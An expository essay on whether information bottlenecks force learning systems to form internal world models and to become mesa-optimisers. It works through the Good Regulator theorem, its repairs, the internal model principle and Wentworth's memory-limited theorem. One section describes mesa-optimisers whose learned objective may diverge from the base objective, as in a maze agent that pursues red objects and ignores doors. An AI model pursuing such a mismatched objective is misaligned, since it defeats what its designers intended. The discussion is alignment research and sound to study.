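# Information bottlenecks as a pressure toward internal world models and mesa-optimisers

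## The claim and the concepts it rests on

An information bottleneck is a limit on how much information can pass from one stage of a system to a later one. Learning systems face several such limits. A robot's camera shows only part of a room, a program has a fixed amount of memory, and a neural network has a fixed number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, think that if such limits put a learning system under enough pressure to economise, it will form a model of its environment and may also become an optimiser, a system that itself searches for good actions.

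In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), an essay on the forum LessWrong, the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that "an information bottleneck can force the use of a model". He likened this to the way a bottleneck can force the use of a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that runs an optimisation process of its own. The essay repairs a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby about regulators, systems that choose outputs to keep some outcome in a desired range. The comparison with mesa-optimisers goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which argued that pressure towards compact policies, the rules by which agents turn what they have seen into actions, favours learned optimisers. More recently, *Institutional AI* (2026) lists compression among three pressures that make mesa-optimisation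 likely in capable systems.

Wentworth's sentence joins two claims with very different support. He offers a proof, under stated conditions, that a bottleneck produces a world model. The claim that it produces an optimiser rests on a plausibility argument, which Hubinger and his co-authors themselves present as a hypothesis. Evidence for either claim is not evidence for the other, because a system can be a model without being an optimiser, or an optimiser without containing a world model. A tide table lets a sailor predict the sea level at noon, but it does not optimise anything. A numerical routine that searches for the minimum of a formula is an optimiser, but it need not hold any information about an outside environment.

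### Measuring what a summary keeps

A small example introduces the quantities involved. A box holds two coins, one that lands heads with probability 3/4 and another that lands heads with probability 1/4. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it twice. Y is the coin drawn, and X is the record of the two tosses.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a variable Y is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), which is 1 bit if Y is one of two equally likely coins. The record X has four possible values. HH and TT each have probability 5/16, and HT and TH each have probability 3/16, so the entropy of X is about 1.95 bits.

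The posterior is the set of probabilities one should assign to the hidden variable after seeing the data. The heads-heavy coin gives two heads with probability 9/16 and the other coin with probability 1/16, so after two heads the posterior probability of the heads-heavy coin is 0.9. After two tails it is 0.1. After one of each, in either order, it is 0.5.

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces your uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. A posterior of 0.9 or 0.1 leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and a posterior of 0.5 leaves the full bit. The average, weighted by how often each posterior occurs, is 0.67 bits. The two tosses therefore carry about 0.33 bits of information about the coin, although recording them takes almost 2 bits.

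Most of the record is thus irrelevant to the coin, and some of it can be discarded without losing information about the coin. The number of heads (two, one or none) leads to the same posterior as the full record, which makes it a sufficient statistic. It is also minimal, because merging any two of its three values would lose information about the coin. Storing it takes 1.58 bits, which saves the 0.375 bits needed to record which came first when the tosses differed. Each count gives a different posterior, so storing the count is equivalent to storing the posterior. In general, the smallest summary that keeps all the information the data contain about Y is, up to relabelling, the posterior on Y. This connects a limit on storage to anything one might call a model.

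Real problems are rarely this tidy. Often nearly every record leads to its own slightly different posterior, and an exact summary then saves almost nothing. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review, gives the lack of exact minimal sufficient statistics for most distributions as the reason for a softer formulation, which came from Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*. They look for a summary T of the data X, produced by a rule p(t|x) that may involve chance, and choose the rule so as to

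minimise I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The term I(X;T) is the number of bits the summary keeps about the raw data, so making it small compresses the data. The term I(T;Y) is the number of bits kept about the variable of interest, and the minus sign means that keeping more of them lowers the total. The number β sets how much weight those bits get. At β = 0 the best summary maps all data to a single point. As β grows, the best summary keeps more detail, and in the limit it converges to a minimal sufficient statistic, as TU Berlin's *The Information Bottleneck* explains. In the coin example, the count keeps 1.58 bits about the data and 0.33 bits about Y, so it beats discarding everything once β passes about 4.8. Somewhat below that value, a noisy version of the count does better than either. The full record never beats the count, since it keeps more bits about the data but the same 0.33 about Y. No other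 summary can keep more than 0.33 bits about Y, because processing data cannot add information about Y that the data did not contain.

What counts as a good summary depends on the choice of Y. Tishby and his co-authors use speech as their example. A transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave, and it loses nothing relevant if only the words matter. But it is a poor summary if the speaker's identity matters, in which case the timbre of the voice is a good one. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) makes the general point that no representation is good for every purpose. A bottleneck alone therefore favours a summary of whatever the task rewards, and that summary amounts to a model of the environment only where success depends on enough of the environment. As early as 2000, Shalizi and Crutchfield's *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical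 Relevance Bases* did connect the method to an existing mathematical approach to inferring optimal models.

### Where a limit can sit

People who refer to "the bottleneck" may mean any of four limits, and an argument that works for one may not work for another.

The complete current state of an environment is enough for prediction and control, but an agent that observes only part of it needs its history of observations. The sufficient statistic for that history is a belief over hidden states, b_t = p(s_t | h_t), where s_t is the hidden state at time t and h_t is the history so far. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) treats the memory of learned systems as an approximation to this belief.

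Memory is a separate limit. Even an agent with excellent sensors may not have room to store everything it observes until it acts. Wentworth's theorem concerns this case. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies a related case, in which the agent is given no label identifying its task or environment. The agent observes only its own trajectory, so any information it has about the world must be stored in its memory.

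A third place is the parameters, which limit how long a description the whole policy can have. They trade off against memory, and *MemoWM* (2026) measures this trade-off in a system that stores experience with the help of a learned world model. A larger model adds parameters once but needs fewer bits for each experience it retains. With full training data, growing the model reduced storage from about 4,510 to 4,070 bits per recorded transition, or by roughly a tenth. Whether this saves more space than the extra parameters take up depends on how many transitions are retained. The model size that minimised total storage was about 0.54 million parameters for 10,000 retained transitions and rose towards 29 million over long horizons. A tight limit on total storage can therefore favour either a small or a large world model.

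Finally, training itself supplies a limited number of bits. Training selects one system from many possible ones, and Hubinger and his co-authors measure the strength of this selection by how many times it halves the set of candidates. Going from 1,024 candidate policies to one takes ten halvings, or ten bits. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related bound. If a designer conveys the intended reward to an agent in a message of k bits, the agent's resulting reward can carry at most k bits of information about the intended one. A huge network can have parameters that store a lot of information and still receive few bits about what it should do, and the training method's built-in biases then determine the rest.

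None of these is a limit on computing time, which can have the opposite effect. A table of all products of two three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries but gives each answer in a single lookup, so it is the better choice when time is scarce. The school method for long multiplication takes many steps but fits on an index card, so scarce storage favours it. Search is also short to describe and slow to run, which is why Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on description length to favour mesa-optimisers and a penalty on running time to disfavour them. The phrase "limited resources" hides this conflict because it covers both storage and time. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines a world model as a compression of the physical world's state transitions under finite computational resources, but does not specify which resource is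 scarce.

### Three senses of having a world model

The Shanghai team also notes that researchers have not agreed on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. For the claim at issue, the important distinction is how much one asserts about the inside of the system. Suppose a device records the two coin tosses and then accepts or refuses bets on which coin was tossed, at any odds offered.

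The weakest assertion is that the device behaves as if it had a model. After two heads, an observer can describe the device as believing, at odds of nine to one, that the coin is the heads-heavy one. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved that a description of this kind is available whenever an agent keeps itself and its environment within some set of good states, as a thermostat does when it holds a room between 19 and 25 °C. An observer can then interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that update with each sensor reading. Because the result is so general, the model may be trivial, and the beliefs depend partly on the observer, so a different observer might attribute different ones. Older theorems, which show that an agent acts as if it maximised expected utility if its choices satisfy certain axioms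 of rationality, have a similar weakness. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that one may be able to fit beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing.

A stronger claim is that a correct model could be extracted from the information in the policy. If we offer the betting device many different odds after two heads, the point where it switches from accepting to refusing reveals the 0.9 without anyone opening the case. Richens and colleagues do something similar with agents that are competent at many goals of several steps. Their algorithm gives the agent either-or goals and works out from its choices how likely each action is to lead to each next state. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures the amount of such information rather than extracting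 it. In its setting, an optimal policy contains n log m bits about an environment with n states and m actions available in each, or 16 bits for eight states and four actions. Neither result shows how the agent works inside. The betting test would also recover the 0.9 from a device that held a long table of answers, one for every sequence of tosses at every odds.

The strongest claim is that the system stores a model in identifiable internal variables and uses it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) sets out criteria for this. A simple function, typically a linear probe (a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity), must recover the state of the world from inside the network. A comparably simple function must fail to recover it from the raw input, since otherwise the model was already in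 the data. It must also fail on the output, since otherwise the task itself required the model. For the model to count as causal, changing the internal variable must change the output to match. The paper's standard example is a network trained by an earlier team to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. When the experimenters fixed that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive text. Li and colleagues see no use in crediting a lookup table with a model of tic-tac-toe, even if its predictions are perfect. Their definition covers the state of the world but not the effects of actions, which are what Richens and his co-authors extract, so finding a model by one method does not guarantee finding one by the other.

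Wentworth claims that a regulator must itself use a model, which is stronger than claiming that it behaves like one that does. Much of the classical theory does not establish this stronger claim. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) observes that older results in control and reinforcement learning (training by reward) show that belief states are sufficient for optimal behaviour, but leave open whether they are necessary.

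### Learned optimisers

The other half of the claim uses terms from Hubinger and his co-authors, who define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented within the system. Gradient descent, the usual training method, is an optimiser because it adjusts a network's parameters step by step to improve a score. They call it the base optimiser, and the score the base objective. If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, that network is a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta", to mean one level down), and the objective that guides its search is the mesa-objective. The term "mesa-optimiser" refers to the whole network running this kind of search, not to a separate agent inside it.

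Whether a system is an optimiser depends on how it works internally, not on how it behaves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but only its designer did any searching. Likewise, a chess network that internally compared lines of play and chose the best would be a mesa-optimiser, while one that picked moves using many learned rules of thumb would not be, even if both played the same moves in training. Hubinger defended this criterion in an interview on the podcast AXRP, arguing that the two kinds of network can look identical on the training data and still behave very differently on anything new. The 2019 paper concedes that it is hard to establish whether any particular network qualifies, because there is no general and precise definition of an optimiser and researchers can see only part of what goes on inside a network.

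Alignment researchers care about mesa-optimisers because programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective. Training only requires that the two agree well enough on the training data. Hubinger and his co-authors imagine an agent that learns to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and its training score would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and some other red object, it may competently go to the red object instead of a door. They call the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective inner alignment. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a base objective that matches what the programmers want. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) repeats the standard analogy with human evolution, in which selection for leaving offspring produced creatures who pursue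 pleasure, love and curiosity, and who use contraception. Hubinger and his co-authors offer that analogy only as an evocative one and call their own work speculative. But if limits on information do push training towards learned optimisers, the two objectives could differ even in systems whose designers never meant to build an optimiser.

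## The Good Regulator theorem and what its proof shows

The idea that successful control requires a model comes from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, started from models that engineers were building at the time, such as those of air traffic around New York or hormone levels in pregnant sheep. Engineers hoped these models would help, but a sceptical sponsor could object that some other method might do as well. Conant and Ashby wanted to show that regulation requires making a model. They also concluded that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate an animal's survival successfully and efficiently.

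Conant and Ashby's setting has four variables. Disturbances D, such as snow at an airport, affect the state S of the system, such as the positions of the aircraft. The regulator, here the control tower, produces an output R. A fixed rule, Z = ψ(R, S), determines the outcome Z from the output and the state. Conant and Ashby consider measuring success by whether the outcome falls in a set of good outcomes, whether a numerical error is small, or whether the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), is small. They choose entropy because it also applies to outcomes that can only be sorted into kinds, such as the species of fish in a trawl net. An optimal regulator, in their sense, makes H(Z) as small as ψ and the probabilities of the states allow.

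### From lowest entropy to a function of the state

The proof describes a regulator by the probabilities p(R|S) with which it produces each output in each state. Take a heating controller with three settings, in a room where the outcome depends on the setting and on the weather that night:

| | Cold night | Cool night | Mild night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full heat | stuffy | stuffy | stuffy |
| Low heat | comfortable | comfortable | stuffy |
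| Heat off | chilly | comfortable | comfortable |

Suppose half of all nights are cold, a quarter are cool and a quarter are mild.

The main step is a lemma: an optimal regulator never lets two different outcomes arise from the same state. Suppose the controller uses low heat on cold and cool nights, and on mild nights tosses a fair coin between low heat and off. The room is then comfortable with probability 7/8 and stuffy with probability 1/8, so the outcome has an entropy of 0.54 bits. If the controller instead always switches the heat off on mild nights, every night is comfortable and the entropy falls to zero. (Always using low heat on mild nights would raise it to 0.81 bits, so the direction of the change matters.)

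The same move works in general. If two outcomes have probabilities p_a ≥ p_b, moving a small probability δ from b to a changes the entropy at a rate of log₂[(p_b − δ)/(p_a + δ)], which is negative. So a regulator that lets one state lead to either of two outcomes is not optimal, because it could lower the entropy by always producing, in that state, whichever of the two is more probable overall.

The lemma still permits some randomness. On cool nights, low heat and no heat both make the room comfortable, so a controller could choose between them at random with equally good results. Conant and Ashby remove such randomness by picking one of the equivalent outputs and always using it, and they call the result the simplest optimal regulator. The theorem concludes only that this regulator's output is a deterministic function of the state, R = h(S).

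### The title and the result

The title makes a much stronger claim, that every good regulator must be a model of its system. Conant and Ashby allow that a regulator that makes needless random choices can be just as successful, but they set it aside as unnecessarily complex. The theorem therefore covers only some good regulators, as Virgo and colleagues point out. The abstract also describes the simplest optimal regulator as isomorphic with the system, which ordinarily means that the two match part for part. But the function h can map several system states to the same regulator state. For example, a controller that uses low heat on cold and cool nights and none on mild ones is optimal, yet its setting doesn't show whether a night was cold or cool.

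A more serious fault is that this notion of a model excludes hardly anything. With three states and three settings there are 27 deterministic controllers, and the output of every one is a function of the state. One of the 27 switches the heat off on cold and cool nights and uses low heat on mild ones. Its outcomes have an entropy of 1.5 bits, and no deterministic controller does worse, but it is as much a model in this sense as the best controller. A controller stuck on full heat also qualifies, because a constant function is still a function of the state. So does the identity function, although nobody would call copying S to the output modelling.

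Conant and Ashby knew that "model" was hard to define. They considered a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a relief map of Switzerland with exaggerated heights and a subway plan that keeps only the connections, and they found no natural boundary between models and everything else. They also remarked that adjusting the definitions could make almost any assertion true, including the one in their title.

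The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state. In the paper's main diagram, the regulator receives information about the disturbance, but the proof works with p(R|S), which lets the output depend on the exact state. As Wentworth noted, this is fine if the regulator's observations fully determine the state. The theorem does not apply if those observations come from, for example, an unreliable thermometer. Li and colleagues saw no immediate use for the theorem in studying neural networks, partly because its premises are highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

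In the theorem, "simplest" means only that the regulator uses no randomness. A lookup table with a million unrelated entries is as simple, in this sense, as a one-line rule. The theorem puts no limit on memory or description length, so it gives a regulator no reason to use a compact summary.

Finally, low entropy need not mean a good outcome. A controller that always uses full heat makes the room stuffy every night, so the outcome has zero entropy and the controller is optimal by the theorem's measure. This controller needs no thermometer, so a regulator can be optimal by this measure with no information about the system. Four of the 27 deterministic controllers reach zero entropy, and two of those, including this one, make the room stuffy every night.

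Wentworth has replied that one can re-express a goal as entropy. Suppose each outcome has a utility U, and utilities have an upper limit. Subtracting a large enough constant makes them all negative without changing which policy is best. One then attaches random coin flips carrying −U bits to each outcome. A utility of −2 gets two fair flips, and a biased coin supplies any fraction of a bit. The average number of random bits is −E[U], so minimising it maximises expected utility.

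This construction shows that entropy can encode a goal, but it does not repair the 1970 proof. Wentworth accepts that the proof fails here, since the flips leave the outcome random even when S and R are fixed. The average he uses also differs from the quantity in the theorem, the total entropy H(Z), which includes uncertainty about which utility will occur. A guaranteed utility of −2 gives 2 bits. An even chance of −1 or −2 is better on average, but its total entropy is 2.5 bits, an average of 1.5 from the flips plus 1 from the uncertainty about the utility, which the length of the list reveals. A regulator that minimised total entropy would choose the guaranteed −2, which is the worse option.

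### Repairs without a memory limit

Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* keeps entropy as the measure of success but drops two of the original assumptions. The regulator's observation X may leave the state S uncertain, and the outcome may be partly random even when the state and the output are fixed.

Partial observation is harder to handle when the goal is to minimise entropy than when it is to maximise expected utility. A regulator can maximise expected utility by choosing the best output for each observation separately, but this does not necessarily minimise the overall entropy of the outcome, which also depends on how outcomes vary across observations. Suppose a regulator guarantees a comfortable room after one observation and a chilly room after another. The outcome is certain given either observation, but if the two observations are equally likely, it has one bit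 of entropy overall.

Harwood gets round this by varying what the regulator does after one observation while holding the rest of its behaviour fixed. Suppose it uses one output with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The distribution of outcomes is then qP₁ + (1 − q)P₂, where P₁ is the distribution from always using the first output and P₂ the distribution from always using the second. Entropy is concave, so it is lowest at q = 0 or q = 1 unless P₁ and P₂ are identical. If they are identical, the randomness is unnecessary, and Harwood removes it as Conant and Ashby did. A similar argument shows that the regulator should respond the same way to any two observations that lead to the same posterior on S. With the two coins in the box, for example, it should treat heads-then-tails like tails-then-heads.

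Harwood says a regulator has a model if it behaves like one that first calculates the posterior and then acts on the posterior alone. He stresses that the theorem concerns only inputs and outputs, so it implies nothing about internal structure beyond consistency with that behaviour. The theorem also does not imply that different posteriors produce different outputs. In some settings a good regulator gives the same output whatever it observes, so its behaviour reveals nothing about any posterior. Wentworth's memory-limited theorem supplies the further conditions needed to close this gap.

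Virgo and colleagues changed the notion of a model instead, to the beliefs that an observer can attribute to an agent. Their proof works with combinations of an agent state and an environment state. The agent counts as a good regulator if the set of good combinations contains some non-empty region that the combined system, once inside, never leaves. The observer can then assign a belief to each internal state x:

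ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) lies in that region}.

An internal state x counts as the belief that the environment is in one of the states that can accompany x while regulation succeeds. For example, if the heater is on only at temperatures from 19 to 22 °C while a thermostat keeps a room within its limits, the internal state "heater on" counts as the belief that the room is between 19 and 22 °C.

The theorem is that regulation of this kind is equivalent to having beliefs that update consistently and always imply that the goal is currently met. After each action and sensor reading, the new belief must include every environment state that the old belief and the reading leave possible. It may also include states that they rule out, which amounts to forgetting. The proof assumes deterministic systems and discrete time steps, but not that the agent observes its whole environment.

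Virgo and colleagues illustrate the trivial case with a doorstop. It has only one internal state, so its only belief, which never changes, is that the world is in some state from which the door will stay open. The same theorem also covers a detective whose beliefs change as the evidence gradually rules out suspects. Conant and Ashby thought their result justified designers in starting with a model. Virgo and colleagues don't draw that advice from theirs, since people can build a good doorstop without starting with a model.

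Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, measures a model by the length of programs. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Ruffini treats the world W and the regulator R as two deterministic programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps. R is a good regulator if it makes the world's output more compressible, and the size of the improvement is

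Δ = K(output with the regulator off) − K(output with the regulator on).

The regulator contains a model of the world if the two programs share information, so that knowing one shortens the description of the other. The amount they share is M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R).

Ruffini gives every program a prior probability that halves with each extra bit of length. The main theorem then bounds the probability of any particular pair, given the regulated output and the complexity of the unregulated one:

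P(W,R | output) ≤ C · 2^M(W:R) · 2^(−Δ), where C is a constant.

If the output is simple, the world's program W and the regulator R probably have a short joint description. But W must be long on its own, because it can print the complex unregulated output. The joint description can therefore be short only if W and R share many bits, and the bound halves for each bit that M(W:R) falls short of Δ.

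Ruffini infers from this that M(W:R) is very probably within a few bits of Δ. That does not follow, because the bound applies to each pair separately, and many improbable pairs can have a large total probability. Consider a world that emits b bits of random static unless it receives a mute signal, and a regulator that always sends the signal. Muting makes the output very simple, so Δ is close to b, but the regulator contains almost no information about the static. Each such world has a probability of about 2^(−b), but there are roughly 2^b of them, one for each possible sequence of static. A large improvement in compressibility is therefore weaker evidence of a model than Ruffini suggests, unless the regulator has no easy way to silence the world.

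### The case for control without models

One tradition in robotics and artificial life holds that much competent behaviour needs no model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built mobile robots from layers of simple behaviours that linked sensors to motors, and argued that a robot can consult the world directly instead of a stored description of it. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined vehicles with two light sensors and two motors. If each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, a lamp to the left speeds up the right wheel, and the vehicle turns towards the lamp and accelerates. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, the vehicle turns away. An onlooker might think these vehicles are aggressive or afraid, but they store nothing, because the speed of their wheels depends only on the current light.

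Virgo and colleagues count Braitenberg's vehicles among the apparent counterexamples to Conant and Ashby. A vehicle's wheel speed is a function of the light, which already satisfies the 1970 definition of a model, so the vehicles are not strict counterexamples, but they do show how little that definition requires. The case against stored models is strongest when the sensors supply everything relevant at the moment of action. A vehicle that had to return to a lamp that had gone out would need some record of where the lamp had been.

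In the discussion under Harwood's essay, a critic argued that a room thermostat holds whatever temperature the user sets without modelling or learning anything, and that the theorem leaves out all such feedback controllers. In the theorem's setting, the regulator never observes the outcome, and a narrow spread of temperatures around 40 °C would score as well as an equally narrow one around the desired 25 °C. Harwood replied that the setting is a toy model for studying optimisation and that low entropy is often necessary for reaching a goal but not sufficient.

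Conant and Ashby called feedback "error-controlled regulation" and thought it primitive. When a cow's blood cools, its brain increases heat production, but the blood has to cool first, so some variation always remains. If icy air streams past the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold, and the cow starts to warm itself before its blood temperature falls. Conant and Ashby concluded that regulation can in principle be perfect only when the regulator responds to the cause of a disturbance rather than to the resulting error.

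### The internal model principle

Control theorists have shown that feedback can eventually remove an error, provided the controller contains a particular kind of model. If a heater supplies 500 watts for every degree the room is below its target, and holding the room steady takes 1,000 watts, the temperature must settle two degrees below the target, because a smaller error would produce too little heat. Raising the response to 5,000 watts per degree shrinks the error to 0.2 degrees but does not remove it.

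An integrator does remove it. The integrator adds up the error over time, and the heater's power follows the running total. The total grows while the room is too cold and stops changing when the error reaches zero, at which point the heater supplies a steady 1,000 watts. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) gives the integrator as a familiar example of an internal model. A constant heat loss comes from a source whose state does not change, and an integrator's state does not change either when the error is zero. To cancel a sine-wave disturbance, a controller needs an oscillator of the same frequency.

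*The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (Francis and Wonham, 1975) established the general result for linear systems. For stability and regulation to survive small changes in the system's parameters, the controller must receive feedback of the variable it regulates, and the feedback loop must contain a suitable copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbances and the reference signals (the targets the system has to follow). For systems with several inputs and outputs, *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) gives a condition of this kind that is necessary and sufficient for a stabilising controller to regulate robustly. The internal model is necessary even when there are no disturbances and the controller only has to follow reference signals.

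Wonham later restated the principle using only sets and functions, which makes the reasoning easier to follow. A signal generator outside the controller runs by itself, unaffected by the controller. From any starting point, the whole system settles into a condition in which the error is zero and the generator's state determines everything else. While the error is zero, the controller receives no outside influence. The controller's behaviour over time must also distinguish the generator's states, a condition called detectability. Once the error is zero, the controller must keep matching a signal that may still be changing, without any input to guide it, and it can do so only if its own dynamics reproduce the generator's.

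In symbols, let γ assign to each generator state e the controller state that accompanies it, and let α_E and α_C advance the generator and the controller by one step. Then

γ(α_E(e)) = α_C(γ(e)),

and γ never merges two generator states. If regulation has to stay perfect under a rich enough range of parameter changes, one need not assume the feedback condition, because it follows as well.

This conclusion is stronger than Conant and Ashby's because it constrains how the controller's own state changes and requires a faithful copy of the signal generator. For example, perfect regulation against a constant heat loss requires an integrator, which is a model of a constant signal. The controller does not need a copy of the room. As Ruffini notes, it needs only enough information about the room to keep the system stable and detect errors.

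The conditions are also strict. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* that many controllers keep responding to their inputs even while regulation succeeds. A controller that has to stay within a margin of error in a noisy environment must react to the noise, so it never runs on its own dynamics alone. According to Ruffini, an ordinary on-off thermostat also falls outside the principle, because it has no integrator and lets the temperature cycle around the target instead of settling there.

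Baltieri and his co-authors find it hardest to justify the assumption that, once the system has settled, each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. Without this assumption, they can still prove that the controller models the whole system, including itself, rather than the environment alone. They define a model as a map from one system onto another that is consistent with how both change over time. An outside theorist can construct such a map even if no separate component inside the controller serves as the model.

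The conclusion is weaker still for nonlinear systems. *Adaptation and regulation with signal detection implies internal model* proves that the internal model can reproduce all the relevant input signals, but needs stronger hypotheses to show that it contains a copy of their generator. In all of these versions, the controller needs a model because it receives no signal once the error is zero, not because it is short of memory. It may store any amount of other information.

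## How limited memory can force a regulator to store a model

The internal model principle requires a model regardless of how much memory the controller has. Wentworth's theorem, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, instead assumes that memory is limited. People have nicknamed it the "Gooder Regulator" theorem, according to *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*.

Wentworth's regulator receives information in two stages. It first receives data X about the system and keeps only a summary, M. When it is time to act, it receives further data, Z. (Conant and Ashby used Z for the outcome.) Its output R can therefore depend only on M and Z. How good the outcome is depends on R, the system's state S and Z, which in effect selects the game the regulator has to play.

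A doctor examines a patient on Monday and writes a short note. On Friday, a colleague who has only the note must say whether the patient can fly, drive or have an operation. The doctor does not know on Monday which of these questions will come up, so the note has to cover whatever in the patient's condition bears on any of them, but it can omit irrelevant details such as the colour of the patient's coat.

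The theorem has four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions, meaning that it maximises expected utility.
- Information arrives in more than one stage, and the regulator has to keep the earlier part until it decides.
- Storage is costly, so M holds as little information as optimal decisions allow.
- Z can select enough different games. Whenever two possible values of X lead to different posteriors on S, at least one value of Z makes the best output differ between them.

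If all four hold, M is equivalent to the posterior on S given X. Two sets of early data leave the regulator with the same memory exactly when they lead to the same posterior.

### Why the memory matches the posterior

The proof compares any two possible values of the early data, x and x′. Write p_x(s) for the posterior probability of state s after x, and u(r, s, z) for the expected utility of output r in state s when the later data are z. Once z arrives, the best output is the one that maximises

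Σ_s p_x(s) u(r, s, z).

A strategy specifies an output for every possible z. When the regulator receives x, it must store enough information to carry out the best strategy later.

Suppose x and x′ lead to the same posterior. Then for every z, the sum is the same for both, so the same strategy is best for both. Storing different memories for x and x′ would use storage on a difference that never affects the regulator's choices, so a regulator with minimal memory stores the same memory for both.

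Now suppose x and x′ lead to different posteriors. By the fourth condition, some z makes the best output after x differ from the best output after x′. The regulator receives the same z in both cases, so only M can tell it which case it is in. If M were the same as well, the output would be the same and would be wrong in at least one case. An optimal regulator therefore keeps x and x′ apart. Together the two steps give

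M(x) = M(x′) if and only if p_x = p_x′.

Wentworth simplifies the proof by assuming that only one strategy is optimal. If several are optimal, the merging step still works, because a regulator that minimises memory will break ties in whichever way lets it merge more. The separating step, however, then needs a stronger fourth condition, that for some z, x and x′ have no best output in common. The proof also assumes that each variable has finitely many values. In the discussion under the essay, Wentworth said that taking limits can remove this restriction, given a consistent notion of minimal information.

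A set of games that meets the fourth condition always exists. *Natural Abstraction* (2023), an essay that extends the theorem, constructs a game to separate any two different posteriors p and q. Treat each posterior as a vector with one entry per state, and write |p| for its length. In state s, option A gives a payoff of p(s)/|p| and option B gives q(s)/|q|. Someone whose beliefs are p expects |p| from option A, but from option B expects only the length of p's projection onto the direction of q, which is shorter. Someone whose beliefs are q prefers option B for the same reason. Since one game per pair is enough, n different posteriors need at most n(n − 1)/2 games. But no fixed, finite list of games works for every system, because two posteriors can be so close that every game on the list has the same best output for both.

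The idea goes back to David Blackwell's work in the early 1950s on comparing sources of information. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) restates the classical result that more information never hurts an agent that updates by Bayes' law, and strictly helps in at least one decision problem. So a regulator whose memory merges two different posteriors must do worse in some decision problem than one that keeps them separate. The theorem assumes that the regulator's environment includes such a problem, which may not be true.

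### Two tosses and two payments

In a variant of the earlier coin example, one coin lands heads with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. Someone picks one of them at random and tosses it twice while the regulator watches. Later the regulator must choose between a sure payment, equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75, and a bet that pays 1 if the coin is the 0.8 one. S is the chosen coin, X is the record of the tosses, Z is the size of the sure payment and R is the regulator's choice.

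Two heads come up with probability 0.34, and the 0.8 coin accounts for 0.32 of that, so the posterior after two heads is 0.32/0.34, or 0.94. The bet is worth exactly its posterior probability, which gives these best choices:

| Tosses | Probability | Posterior on the 0.8 coin | If the sure payment is 0.25 | If the sure payment is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 0.34 | 0.94 | bet | bet |
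| One of each | 0.32 | 0.50 | bet | take the payment |
| Two tails | 0.34 | 0.06 | take the payment | take the payment |

Any two rows differ in at least one of the last two columns, so these two payments make a rich enough set of games. Heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads lead to the same posterior, so the regulator can merge them and store only the number of heads. This cuts its memory from 1.90 to 1.58 bits without changing any of its choices. Only 0.46 of those 1.58 bits are information about the coin.

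With three memory values, the regulator's expected payoff is 0.94 after two heads, 0.625 after one of each (the average of 0.5 and 0.75) and 0.5 after two tails. Weighting these by their probabilities gives 0.32 + 0.20 + 0.17 = 0.69. With no memory, its posterior is always 0.5 and its expected payoff is 0.625.

With two values, the regulator does best by remembering whether both tosses were heads. If they were not, the posterior is 0.18/0.66, or 0.27, so it bets when the payment is 0.25 and takes the payment when it is 0.75. Those cases contribute (0.18 + 0.66 × 0.75)/2 = 0.3375, and two heads contribute 0.32 as before, for a total of 0.6575. Remembering whether both tosses were tails does equally well.

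| What the regulator stores | Memory in bits | Expected pay-off |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.625 |
| Whether both tosses were heads | 0.92 | 0.6575 |
| The first toss only | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| The number of heads | 1.58 | 0.69 |
| The full record | 1.90 | 0.69 |

A memory limit alone does not make a regulator store the posterior. With room for only two values, the best regulator stores the same value when the two coins are equally likely as when the coin is almost certainly the 0.2 one. Only requiring a performance of 0.69 rules this out. Wentworth's conditions minimise memory only among regulators that already play optimally. If a designer instead fixes the memory size in advance and then looks for the best play it allows, the resulting regulator may store less than the posterior.

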